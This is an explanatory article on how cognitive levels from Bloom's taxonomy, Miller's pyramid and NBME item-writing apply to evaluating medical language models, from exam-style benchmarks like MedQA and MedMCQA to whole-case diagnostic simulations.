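# Cognitive Levels in the Evaluation of Medical AI

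## What are cognitive levels, and how do medical tests use them?

A cognitive level is the kind of thinking a task requires. One task may require remembering what a drug does, another choosing a drug for a patient whose symptoms and test results are given, and a third deciding which tests to order when the chart is almost empty. Educators have sorted exam questions by cognitive level since the 1950s, and medical examiners later adopted the practice. Researchers now sort tests of artificial intelligence the same way, especially tests of large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text and write text in response to requests.

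Such models already have several uses in medicine. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists software agents that review medical records and chatbots that talk directly with patients. Researchers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the first in medicine, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the series of tests that American states rely on to license doctors. A model's MedQA score is a percentage, which alone does not show what kind of thinking produced the answers. McKinney and colleagues write that such question sets capture factual recall more than usefulness in practice. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as recall, a question educators had to settle long before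 language models existed.

### Bloom's taxonomy

Benjamin Bloom was associate director of the University of Chicago's Board of Examinations, which had to prepare comprehensive examinations every year. He hoped to save labour by sharing questions with other universities, but they needed a common way to describe what each question measured. Krathwohl, who took part in the work, recounts in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* that Bloom recruited measurement specialists from across the United States. The group met about twice a year from 1949 and published the *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* in 1956.

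The taxonomy sorts what students should be able to do into six categories, from simple to complex. The categories were assumed to be cumulative, so that a student had to master each one before the next. In 2001 a group that again included Krathwohl published a revision that kept six categories but turned the nouns into verbs, renamed three and swapped the top two.

| Revised level (2001) | Original level (1956) | What the student does |
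|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | Retrieves something from memory |
| Understand | Comprehension | Works out what material means, for instance by explaining or summarising it |
| Apply | Application | Carries out a procedure in a given situation |
| Analyze | Analysis | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate |
| Evaluate | Evaluation (then sixth) | Judges something against criteria |
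| Create | Synthesis (then fifth) | Puts elements together into a plan or product |

The revision also split the old bottom level, "Knowledge," which had covered both what a student knows and the act of remembering it. An examiner now classifies a question twice, by the type of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural, or knowledge about one's own thinking) and by what the student does with it. This distinction is useful in medicine. For example, when a student recites the steps for inserting a chest drain, the knowledge is procedural, but the student is only remembering it.

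The revision also made the hierarchy less strict. Krathwohl concedes that the revised categories overlap. For example, explaining something (Understand) can be harder than carrying out a familiar procedure (Apply). He still expects the midpoints of the six categories to run from simple to complex, though how far such levels build on one another is open to doubt.

Educators mostly used the taxonomy to audit courses and examinations. They labeled every question and counted the labels, and according to Krathwohl they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recognition and recall. Sixty or seventy years later, people who audit medical AI benchmarks complain of much the same emphasis.

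### Two levels on paper

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops questions for the USMLE, uses two categories instead of six. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) separates recall of a fact, which needs only rote memory, from application of knowledge, which requires the examinee to reach a conclusion, make a prediction or choose a course of action that memory alone would not give.

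They show the difference with two versions of a question about venous thromboembolism, or blood clots in the veins. In the recall version, the examinee reads that a woman has this diagnosis and picks the treatment. The application version describes a patient without naming the disease. A 47-year-old woman arrives with shortness of breath and pain in her left leg a day after a ten-hour flight. She takes an oral contraceptive, and her left calf is more than two centimetres larger than her right. The examiner can then ask for the diagnosis, the next test or the treatment, and the examinee must recognise the clot to answer any of these. A short written description of a patient like this one, with the information needed to answer, is called a vignette. Billings and colleagues also object that recall questions that give the disease and ask for the symptoms reverse the order of medical practice,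 in which patients arrive with symptoms and the doctor has to identify the disease.

Both versions can be multiple-choice. A handout from the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Writing Multiple-Choice Questions for the Basic and Clinical Sciences* gives two example questions about a swollen knee. The first names a torn anterior cruciate ligament and asks what causes the swelling. The second describes a college footballer who took a hard sideways tackle and heard a loud pop. The five answer options are identical, but only the second question requires the student to work out what has torn.

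*The assessment of professional competence* (Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) reviewed decades of research on students and doctors and concluded that what a test measures depends more on the task it sets than on the format of the answer. Whether a question is multiple-choice or essay therefore does not establish whether it tests facts or understanding. A language model could in principle be more sensitive to format than human examinees are.

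### Miller's pyramid

George Miller was a physician who researched medical education. According to Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, he complained that medical schools put too much weight on what students knew and too little on how they would behave with a patient. In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990), Miller proposed a pyramid with four tiers: knows, knows how, shows how, and does.

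Written exams test the two lower levels. Ordinary multiple-choice questions test "knows", while essays, problem-solving exercises and longer questions based on a patient scenario test "knows how". According to van der Vleuten and colleagues, the written certifying examinations in the United States and Canada have moved entirely from "knows" to "knows how" by using short vignettes.

The "shows how" level tests performance, usually with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move through a series of timed stations. At one station a student might take a history from a simulated patient, a person trained to present a medical problem realistically, and at another carry out a physical examination. An examiner fills in a standard checklist as the student works.

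"Does" means real work with real patients. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, requires observation to be routine or covert, because a doctor who knows that a particular consultation is being assessed is taking a test again. Assessors therefore use clinical records, ratings from supervisors, colleagues and patients, or trained patients who visit the doctor's surgery. The top tier rests on the idea that watching actual practice is a much better guide to routine performance than testing, which Norcini considered sensible but unproved.

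Bloom's taxonomy ranks kinds of thinking, while Miller's pyramid ranks how close an assessment comes to practice. Tasks that rank high on one often rank high on the other, but not always. Taking a blood pressure at an OSCE station is high on Miller's pyramid but involves little thought. Finding the flaw in a published drug trial is evaluation, near the top of Bloom's taxonomy, but a student can do it on a written test, which is lower on Miller's pyramid.

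Witheridge and colleagues think medical schools have suffered from confusing a test's realism with the thinking it measures. An OSCE checklist records which questions a student asked the patient and the student's final diagnosis. It doesn't record why the student chose those questions, and a student can reach the right diagnosis through bad reasoning. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year students in which OSCE scores did not correlate with diagnostic reasoning or accuracy. The study was small, as they acknowledge, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating realistic exams as tests of reasoning.

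The same confusion can easily arise in AI evaluation. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands Miller's four tiers to five for language models and matches the highest, which includes multi-turn diagnostic conversations and discharge summaries, to "does". Its benchmark has 1,000 stored samples at each level. The top-level tasks may well be demanding, but stored samples are not practice by Norcini's definition, so a model that does well on them has not reached "does". Bloom's levels are more useful than Miller's for sorting benchmarks by the thinking they require.

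### Recall, application and multi-step decision-making

Three levels are enough for most of what researchers have argued about in medical AI.

- **Recall** is the lowest: producing or recognising a medical fact that one has learned.
- **Application** is the middle level: using medical knowledge on a problem that comes with the relevant information.
- **Multi-step decision-making** is the highest: choosing what to find out, then deciding on the results, over several steps that depend on one another.

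The lower two levels, recall and application, are the NBME's. The third, multi-step decision-making, includes choosing what to ask the patient and which tests to run, which the writer of a vignette has already done. The three levels correspond loosely to Bloom's categories. Recall is Remember, application covers Understand, Apply and much of Analyze, and multi-step decision-making reaches up to Evaluate and Create, where the 2001 revision puts planning. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses three similar levels for its benchmark, based partly on Bloom and partly on the stages of a doctor's training.

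Acute appendicitis, a sudden inflammation of the appendix, can supply a task at each level.

A recall question might be "Where does the pain of appendicitis typically settle?" The answer is the lower right side of the abdomen. Someone can memorize this without being able to locate a patient's appendix.

In an application question, the examinee reads about a 24-year-old woman whose abdominal pain began around the navel a day ago and has since moved to the lower right. She has lost her appetite and vomited once. Her temperature is 38.1 °C, pressing on the lower right of her abdomen hurts, her white-cell count is high and a pregnancy test is negative. The examinee must identify the most likely diagnosis. The examinee still needs the fact from the recall question, but also has to recognize that it applies to this woman and that the other findings fit the same diagnosis.

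Multi-step decision-making can be tested by giving only the first sentence of the same case, in which a 24-year-old woman has had abdominal pain for a day. The examinee has to find out where the pain started and whether it moved, examine her, and think of ordering a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause similar pain and can be fatal. A positive result changes what the examinee should investigate next. If the result is negative, the examinee still has to choose between scanning her and calling a surgeon immediately, and then decide on treatment. An examinee who forgets the pregnancy test may never realize it was missing, and will make every later decision without its result. This type of test, in which a model must request findings and tests before committing to a diagnosis or plan, is called a whole-case simulation.

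Doctors take a version of this test themselves in Step 3, the last stage of the licensing examination, which includes the exercises described in USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations*. The examinee reads a brief description of a patient with vital signs and a history, types orders in free text, and moves a simulated clock forward to see the results as the patient improves or deteriorates. Examinees gain credit for sound orders and lose it for risky, unnecessary ones. They may get no credit for a correct decision made late or out of sequence.

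One practice case shows how much the order of actions matters. A man has a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in his chest has collapsed a lung, and he is in immediate danger. The examinee should release the air with a needle as soon as the physical examination reveals the problem. The score drops if the examinee orders a chest X-ray first, which delays treatment, or doesn't order one afterwards to check that the lung has expanded. A single multiple-choice question about chest X-rays could not test both decisions.

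Tests like this have a mixed record with human candidates. In an earlier paper-based version, called patient management problems, examiners scored a candidate's path through a long case. Van der Vleuten and colleagues report that performance on one case poorly predicted performance on the next, even within the same field. They also judge that these elaborate and costly cases added little to what short scenarios already measured. The same inconsistency between cases appeared in practically every kind of medical test. The remedy is to use many cases, which is expensive when each one is long.

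### Level and difficulty

A question at a higher cognitive level is not necessarily harder. Examiners measure difficulty separately, as the percentage of examinees who answer correctly, and that percentage can change while the level stays the same. For example, Billings and colleagues give results for a sample question that 90% of the strongest quarter of students and 60% of the weakest quarter answered correctly.

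A recall question can be very hard. One example asks which gene is defective in pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a rare disease in which tiny stones form in the lungs. Most doctors would not know the answer, SLC34A2, and clinical reasoning would not help them find it. The vignette of the young woman with appendicitis is an application question because the student must put the findings together, but it is a textbook presentation that nearly every medical student would get right.

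Difficulty also varies within a level. Billings and colleagues advise giving first-year students vignettes with classic symptoms, and giving candidates for a specialist certificate some details that do not fit the pattern. They note that a 30-year-old farmer who wheezes and is short of breath most likely has asthma, even though his occupation suggests farmer's lung. Questions can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to medicine. In another of their examples, only 2% of students chose the "correct" answer, almost certainly because the answer key was wrong.

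A falling score is therefore hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that clinicians, too, scored lower on the upper levels of their benchmark and rated them harder. These results show that the upper levels are more difficult. Those levels may also require a different kind of thinking, but the results don't establish that.

The level of a question can depend on who is answering. Billings and colleagues count recognising a previously seen case as recall. A language model's training data may include many cases, since developers use huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text. McKinney and colleagues warn that a public benchmark can end up in that text. A model trained on a vignette and its answer can solve an application question from memory.

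### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The "construct" is something that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence, depression or clinical reasoning, and the test score stands in for it.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, illustrate construct validity with a depression questionnaire. The questionnaire could predict psychiatrists' diagnoses quite well and still be a poor measure of depression if most of its questions were about sleep and appetite and few were about low mood. They want medical benchmarks to get the same scrutiny. If a high score on MedQA is supposed to show diagnostic reasoning, models with higher scores should also diagnose real patients more accurately, which researchers can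 check against hospital records. To check separately whether a benchmark covers all the skills it should, they suggest using Bloom's taxonomy and Miller's pyramid as ready-made checklists.

Such checks are far from universal. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them outside medicine, and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Even an argument by a benchmark's designers that their tasks better reflected what users want could count as evidence. They also describe how a score can reflect abilities that nobody meant to measure. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model that knows the medicine can still fail because of the format.

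If a benchmark is meant to separate cognitive levels, its application tasks must require models to apply knowledge rather than just recall it, and its scores should reflect that separation. Psychologists expect scores on a good test to correlate more closely with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. If recall and application questions always rank models in the same order, with the same gaps between them, both sets of questions may be measuring the same ability.

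## Why are exam-style question sets called too simple?

Much of the evidence about medical language models comes from exam-style questions, which are multiple-choice questions with one correct option, usually from a medical examination. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on such models from a five-year period used public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies, of which 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing questions, and only 5% used data from the care of real patients.

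Some critics call exam-style questions too simple because they can be answered from memory, and others because the examiner has already done most of the work a doctor would do. Others mean only that the best models now answer nearly every question correctly.

### MedQA and MedMCQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a set of questions from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part has 12,723 questions, and researchers usually report scores on the 1,273 reserved for testing. Each question has four options because Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option.

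A typical American question runs to more than 100 words. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He and his girlfriend use condoms, but he had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip to Cancún. His urine contains white blood cells, but a urine culture is negative. The examinee must pick the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection that a routine urine culture does not detect.

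MedMCQA questions are much shorter, at about 13 words on average. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects about 193,000 of them, covering 21 subjects, from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for those exams. One question asks which drug is a selective COX-2 inhibitor and offers celecoxib, acetaminophen, ketorolac and aspirin. Answering it depends on remembering that celecoxib belongs to this class of painkillers, because the question contains nothing to reason from. Some questions describe a patient, but only briefly. For example, one asks which drug to give a 10-year-old who has been having seizures for 50 minutes.

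### What the questions leave out

As in any vignette, the writer of the chlamydia question has already taken the history and chosen the tests. A doctor would have had to ask about other partners, and the man might not have wanted to say. The vignette includes some irrelevant details, such as the man's diabetes and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, but real records contain far more. Alaa and colleagues used software to count the medical concepts in MedQA vignettes and in notes from a large academic hospital, and found significantly more in the notes, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, point out that exam questions rest on the assumption that the information supplied is enough to choose an answer, whereas a patient's records may contain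 too little.

The answer options also make the questions easier. With four options, random guessing scores 25%. An examinee with partial knowledge, who can rule out lupus and tuberculosis but doesn't know which of the two remaining infections fits, has an even chance of being right. Doctors do not get a list of four diseases that is certain to include the right one. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found in *From Small to Large* that models score much lower on the same questions without the options.

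Each question also ends after one decision, even when the examinee needs several inferences to reach it. In another MedQA question, a 57-year-old man has a wasted forearm with weak reflexes on his right side, while his right leg is stiff. The examinee must recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, and then remember that mutations in the gene SOD1 can cause it, but makes only one choice and never has to act on it. The doctor who sees the man with chlamydia, by contrast, has to decide whether to treat him before all the results are back, which other infections to test for, and what to do about his partners.

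Finally, the scoring rule accepts only one answer, but some medical exam questions have several. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) contains 32,603 questions from French medical exams, and 10,617 of them have two or more correct options. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in that study, answered 73% of the single-answer questions correctly, but chose exactly the right set on only 55% of the questions with several correct options. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and a whole set is harder to guess.

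Sometimes the official answer is doubtful. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran twelve models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, and on 107 questions none gave the official answer. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same alternative. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, checked the answer keys and flagged 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has confirmed this, and models can share a mistake, but some errors are easy to see. Pal and colleagues print a MedMCQA question about the drug of choice for American trypanosomiasis, a parasitic infection. Three of its four options are amphotericin, and only the last one counts as correct.

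### How much of it is reasoning?

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, tried to measure how many benchmark questions need reasoning. They started with MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions already labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge", and trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict the labels. On 100 unseen questions, half of each kind, its predictions matched the labels 81% of the time. A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently matched 79%. The classifier therefore did about as well as the expert, though each disagreed with the labels on about one question in five.

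Thapa and colleagues say experts made the original labels, but that may not be quite right. Bazoge used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the French questions in a similar way, and credits the method to the makers of MedXpertQA.

Thapa and colleagues then applied the classifier to 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks. It marked 32.8% as reasoning-heavy, though the share varied widely between benchmarks.

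| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, four options | Practice cases for the US licensing exams | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedBullets, five options | The same cases with an extra option | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | Expert-level medical questions | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA | US licensing questions | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| NEJM | Questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 603 | 45.4% |
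| Lancet | Questions from *The Lancet* | 412 | 31.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its biology and medicine questions | 147 | 21.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Its health and biology questions | 1,535 | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance-exam questions | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| GPQA | Its biology and health questions | 390 | 3.8% |

The overall share of reasoning-heavy questions, 33%, depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. MedMCQA supplies a third of the questions, and without it the share rises to 45%. In MedQA alone, the classifier marked almost two-thirds of the questions as reasoning-heavy.

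The classifier may also be relying partly on length. Reasoning-heavy questions tend to be much longer, and Thapa and colleagues could predict the label correctly 72% of the time from word count alone. This could simply be because a case with many findings takes more words to describe, but a classifier that relies on length will still mislabel short questions that require reasoning. One of their examples of a knowledge-heavy question describes a four-year-old boy whose left shoulder blade has been too high since birth, and asks which shoulder movement is probably most limited. An examinee who has never learned the answer could try to work it out from the anatomy, which the National Board of Medical Examiners might well classify as application.

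#### The gap between knowledge and reasoning

All the models that Thapa and colleagues tested scored lower on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge questions. The 8-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored 56.9% on knowledge and 44.8% on reasoning. Larger general-purpose models did better on both but still showed a gap. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% on knowledge and 64.3% on reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0% and 68.9%.

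Part of this gap probably comes from mixing easy and hard benchmarks. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones, and its questions are hard in both categories. On knowledge-heavy questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.2% on MedQA but 37.5% on MedXpertQA. A model would therefore score lower on the reasoning-heavy questions even if the need for reasoning did not make them harder.

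This is less of a problem in Bazoge's results because the questions all come from French medical exams. On the single-answer questions, o3 scored 74.8% on those labelled "understanding" and 70.6% on those labelled "reasoning", a gap of about four points. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Bazoge had removed every test question that any of three small models could answer, which may have changed the gap. Still, the twelve-point gap in the other study seems too large to attribute to reasoning alone.

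#### Starting from a wrong answer

Doctors often have to abandon an early impression. To test whether models can do the same, Thapa and colleagues wrote the opening of each model's answer and had the model continue from there. The opening might name a wrong option, express uncertainty, and state that the model would think again. They averaged the results over three wordings.

MedReason, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, roughly what guessing would give. HuatuoGPT-o1 fell from 52.9% to 45.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 71.7% to 68.0%. o4-mini barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.3%.

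Thapa and colleagues report that most models lost a larger share of their original score on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge questions. MedReason lost 59% of its score on reasoning and 49% on knowledge, but in percentage points it lost slightly more on knowledge (27 against 24). HuatuoGPT-o1 lost more on reasoning by either measure.

This test may have more to do with how a model treats its own opening words than with how well it reasons about a diagnosis. Doctors usually change a diagnosis because they get new information, and the test provides none. The weakness was also easy to reduce with training. When Thapa and colleagues added wrong openings to about a quarter of one model's training examples, the share of its score that it lost fell from 19.3% to 4.9%, while its ordinary score rose by only half a point.

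### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Jin and colleagues' best system correctly answered 36.7% of the American MedQA questions in 2020. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 96.9%, or all but 40 of the 1,273. MedMCQA scores have risen less. The table includes earlier results and human scores that Nananukul and Kejriwal collected for comparison with their own tests of fourteen models.

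| | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best system when the set came out (2020 and 2022) | 36.7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.1% | 73.7% |
| Best of fourteen models (September 2026) | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (October 2026) | 96.9% | Not tested |
| Human passing mark | 60% | 50% |
| Human experts | 87% | 90% |

The human figures are approximate. The 90% for MedMCQA matches the average that Pal and colleagues give for the top candidates in the Indian exams, who are not necessarily expert doctors. Jin and colleagues give no human score for MedQA because candidates vary so much.

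MedQA can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it can no longer rank the strong ones. The top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored within one percentage point of each other, which is less than the margin of error. All twelve of the study's main models, including a small one from 2024, answered the same 52% of the questions correctly. Extra reasoning also made little difference when Freyer and colleagues ran three models at a low and a high reasoning setting. Scores changed by −0.9 to +1.3 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

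Researchers disagree about how far saturation extends. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. They describe MultiMedQA, an older collection of medical question sets, as mostly saturated because it consists mainly of recall questions that the best models have mastered. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only MedQA is saturated, since the best model is still six points below the human figure on MedMCQA. Warner and colleagues report averages of 78% on MedQA and 66% on MedMCQA, but these include many small models, so they don't show whether the best models have saturated either set. The average on MedXpertQA was about 24%, which shows that harder multiple-choice questions exist.

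Models don't do best on recall questions, as they should if recall were the part they had mastered. All fourteen of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models scored lower on MedMCQA, which is almost all recall by Thapa and colleagues' count, than on MedQA, which has long vignettes. The best models also scored lower on MedMCQA than on MedBullets, the most reasoning-heavy set in the table above. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, got 83.8% on MedMCQA and 89.1% on MedBullets.

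*MedPRMBench* (2026) reports the same order for its models and offers a likely explanation. Training data contain many American-style vignettes, while MedMCQA covers more subjects, including the basic sciences. Faulty questions probably lower the MedMCQA scores too. Whatever the cause, recall questions can be harder for a model than application questions, so saturation is weak evidence that MedQA tests only recall.

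### Evidence borrowed from human candidates

Alaa and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even if MedQA were much harder. Examiners have refined the American licensing exam over decades by watching how people perform on it, and researchers have compared doctors' scores with their later careers. That work supports using the exam to decide whether a person is ready to practise, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam can be used to judge a language model in the same way.

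The exam is a proxy. It does not need to test everything a doctor does, because people who have the abilities it tests tend to have others it leaves out. A student who can answer the chlamydia question has normally also spent years in hospitals, talked to patients and read untidy charts, but a model can learn to answer it without any of that experience.

Yang and colleagues' results show that a model can do very well on licensing exam questions and badly at triage, a combination that would be strange in a doctor. They tested four models that return a probability for each option in one step, without writing out any reasoning. On MedQA, the best reached 0.99 on a measure of how well the probabilities separate right options from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is not the same as 99% accuracy. The best model of this type in Freyer and colleagues' study answered 89% of MedQA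 correctly. At judging how urgently emergency patients needed care, the best of Yang and colleagues' four models was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses.

The argument allows that MedQA scores may be meaningful for models, but somebody has to check this rather than assume it. Alaa and colleagues checked against hospital records and found that MedQA scores were a poor guide to accuracy on real cases. They point out that a simulated consultation, though more realistic, is also a constructed test that researchers would have to validate.

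### The case for exam questions

The criticism that these sets test only recall applies much more to MedMCQA than to MedQA. Jin and colleagues examined 100 of MedQA's American questions and found that 98 described a patient and asked for an answer such as a diagnosis, a treatment or the next test. The other two asked for a single piece of knowledge. Thapa and colleagues' figure of 65% is lower because their classifier counted only questions that require reasoning, and some patients have textbook presentations that can be recognized without it. By either count, most MedQA questions test more than recall. The chlamydia question, for example, is application by the National Board's definition.

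Models could still be answering from memory, because the questions have been public for years. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing models only the four options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, though they may have inferred some from distinctive options. Across twelve models, accuracy averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on those they could not. Part of that difference may be because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. Familiarity probably helps, but it does not explain most of the score.

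Exam questions also have practical advantages. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $61 to run twelve models on all 3,076 questions with the options shown. Another team can repeat the test and mark it with the answer key, without hiring doctors or relying on a second model's judgement. Alaa and colleagues, despite their criticism, expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models and reproduce results.

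Breadth may be the most important advantage of short exam questions. Pal and colleagues count about 2,400 topics in MedMCQA. Human candidates' performance varies so much from case to case that a reliable test needs many cases. MedQA has more than a thousand short ones, which a model can answer in an afternoon. Writing and marking that many long cases would be impractical for any examiner.

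## Why are whole-case simulations called too complex?

Hospital records and medical journals contain many long cases, so researchers don't have to write their own. They can give a model the opening of a recorded case and release each further finding only when the model requests it.

A whole-case simulation gives a model many more ways to fail than a vignette does. The model may order the wrong test, misread the results of the right one, stop too early, or type a request that the software can't process, and any of these errors can lead to the same wrong diagnosis. A low score is hard to act on because it doesn't show which step failed.

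### Four causes of abdominal pain

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built a simulation from the records of 2,400 real patients in MIMIC-IV, a hospital database with patients' identities removed. All had gone to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain, and each had one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Standard tests can tell these diseases apart, and the records contain the results.

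The model first reads the history of the patient's illness. It can then request a physical examination, laboratory tests and the written reports of scans, over several rounds. When it is confident enough, it states a diagnosis and a treatment plan in its own words, without a list of options to choose from. Hager and colleagues also ran a version in which the model received all the necessary information at the start.

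Data-protection rules kept the researchers from sending the records to companies such as OpenAI, so they tested Meta's Llama 2 and models derived from it. Those models are long out of date, but other researchers have since used the dataset for a full-path diagnosis task.

| Model | Correct diagnosis, all information supplied | Correct diagnosis, model gathers information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
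| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points when the models had to gather the information themselves, but they did badly even when they were given all of it. Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full information. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points less than the doctors. No doctor attempted the task that required gathering the information, so the models' scores on it can't be compared with a doctor's.

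Hager and colleagues also examined individual steps and found problems in nearly all of them. Guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably first. Llama 2 Chat requested one in 98% of cases, but WizardLM did in only 64%. OASST ordered a pancreatic enzyme test for just 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, which helps explain why it diagnosed only 44.1% of them.

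The models were also poor at reading laboratory results. Hager and colleagues gave them a value with its normal range and asked whether the value was below, within or above it. Anyone who can compare two numbers should get every answer right, but WizardLM recognised only 24% of the high values, and OASST, the best of the three models, recognised 77%.

Other failures had little to do with medicine. The models formatted a request incorrectly once every two to four patients and tried to use a nonexistent tool once every two to five. Two specialised medical models, Clinical Camel and Meditron, could not take part in the simulation because their developers had not trained them to follow new instructions. A score of zero would have been accurate, but it would not have measured how much medicine they knew.

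### SDBench

Microsoft's simulation uses much stranger cases. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a loop with three roles. The diagnostic agent, which is the system under test, reads a short summary that does not reveal the disease. On each turn it asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. The gatekeeper, a language model with the full text of the case, supplies the answers. A judge then compares the agent's diagnosis with the true one on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, by Microsoft AI, adds that each investigation has a virtual price based on real health-care spending, so an agent gets a score for cost as well as accuracy.

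A case report contains only the tests that somebody thought worth reporting, and the agent may request one that was left out. Refusing could hint to the agent that the test is irrelevant, so the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result.

Microsoft published its latest results for MAI-DxO in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO as an "orchestrator" that simulates a panel of clinical experts working on a case together. The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of them. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO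 scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone. Teams of specialists would usually take over cases this unusual, but Microsoft did not test them, so the comparison favors the software. Even so, 83% is a high score on cases chosen for their difficulty, and simulations are no longer simply too hard for AI.

Whole-case simulations are still hard to interpret because the overall score doesn't show why a case was missed. MAI-DxO scored 83%, missing about 52 of the 304 cases. In any of those cases, it may never have asked the decisive question, or it may have ordered the right biopsy and misread the result. The gatekeeper may also have invented a misleading finding, or the judge may have marked down a good answer.

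A correct diagnosis can also be misleading. An agent can find the disease by ordering every available test, or by remembering the case from its training data, since the journal publishes these cases. The cost score should expose excessive testing but could reward memorization. A version of MAI-DxO tuned to reduce costs scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

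### Five steps and one score

Suppose that a case takes five steps: taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests, interpreting them and choosing a treatment. A model passes only if it gets all five right. If it does each step correctly 90% of the time, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, it passes

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59% of cases.

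A second model does four steps perfectly and gets the fifth right 59% of the time. It also passes 59% of cases.

The two models need different improvements. If developers raise the second model's weak step to 90%, its total rises to 90%. If they make one of the first model's steps perfect, its total rises only to 66%, because the other four are still imperfect. If the second model's weak step is treatment, a hospital could let it work up patients and leave the treatment to doctors, whereas staff would have to check the first model at every step.

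In practice, mistakes at different steps are often related, which makes the total even less informative. The first model, which is 90% accurate at each step, would pass 90% of cases if all its mistakes fell on the same patients, but only 50% if no two fell on the same patient.

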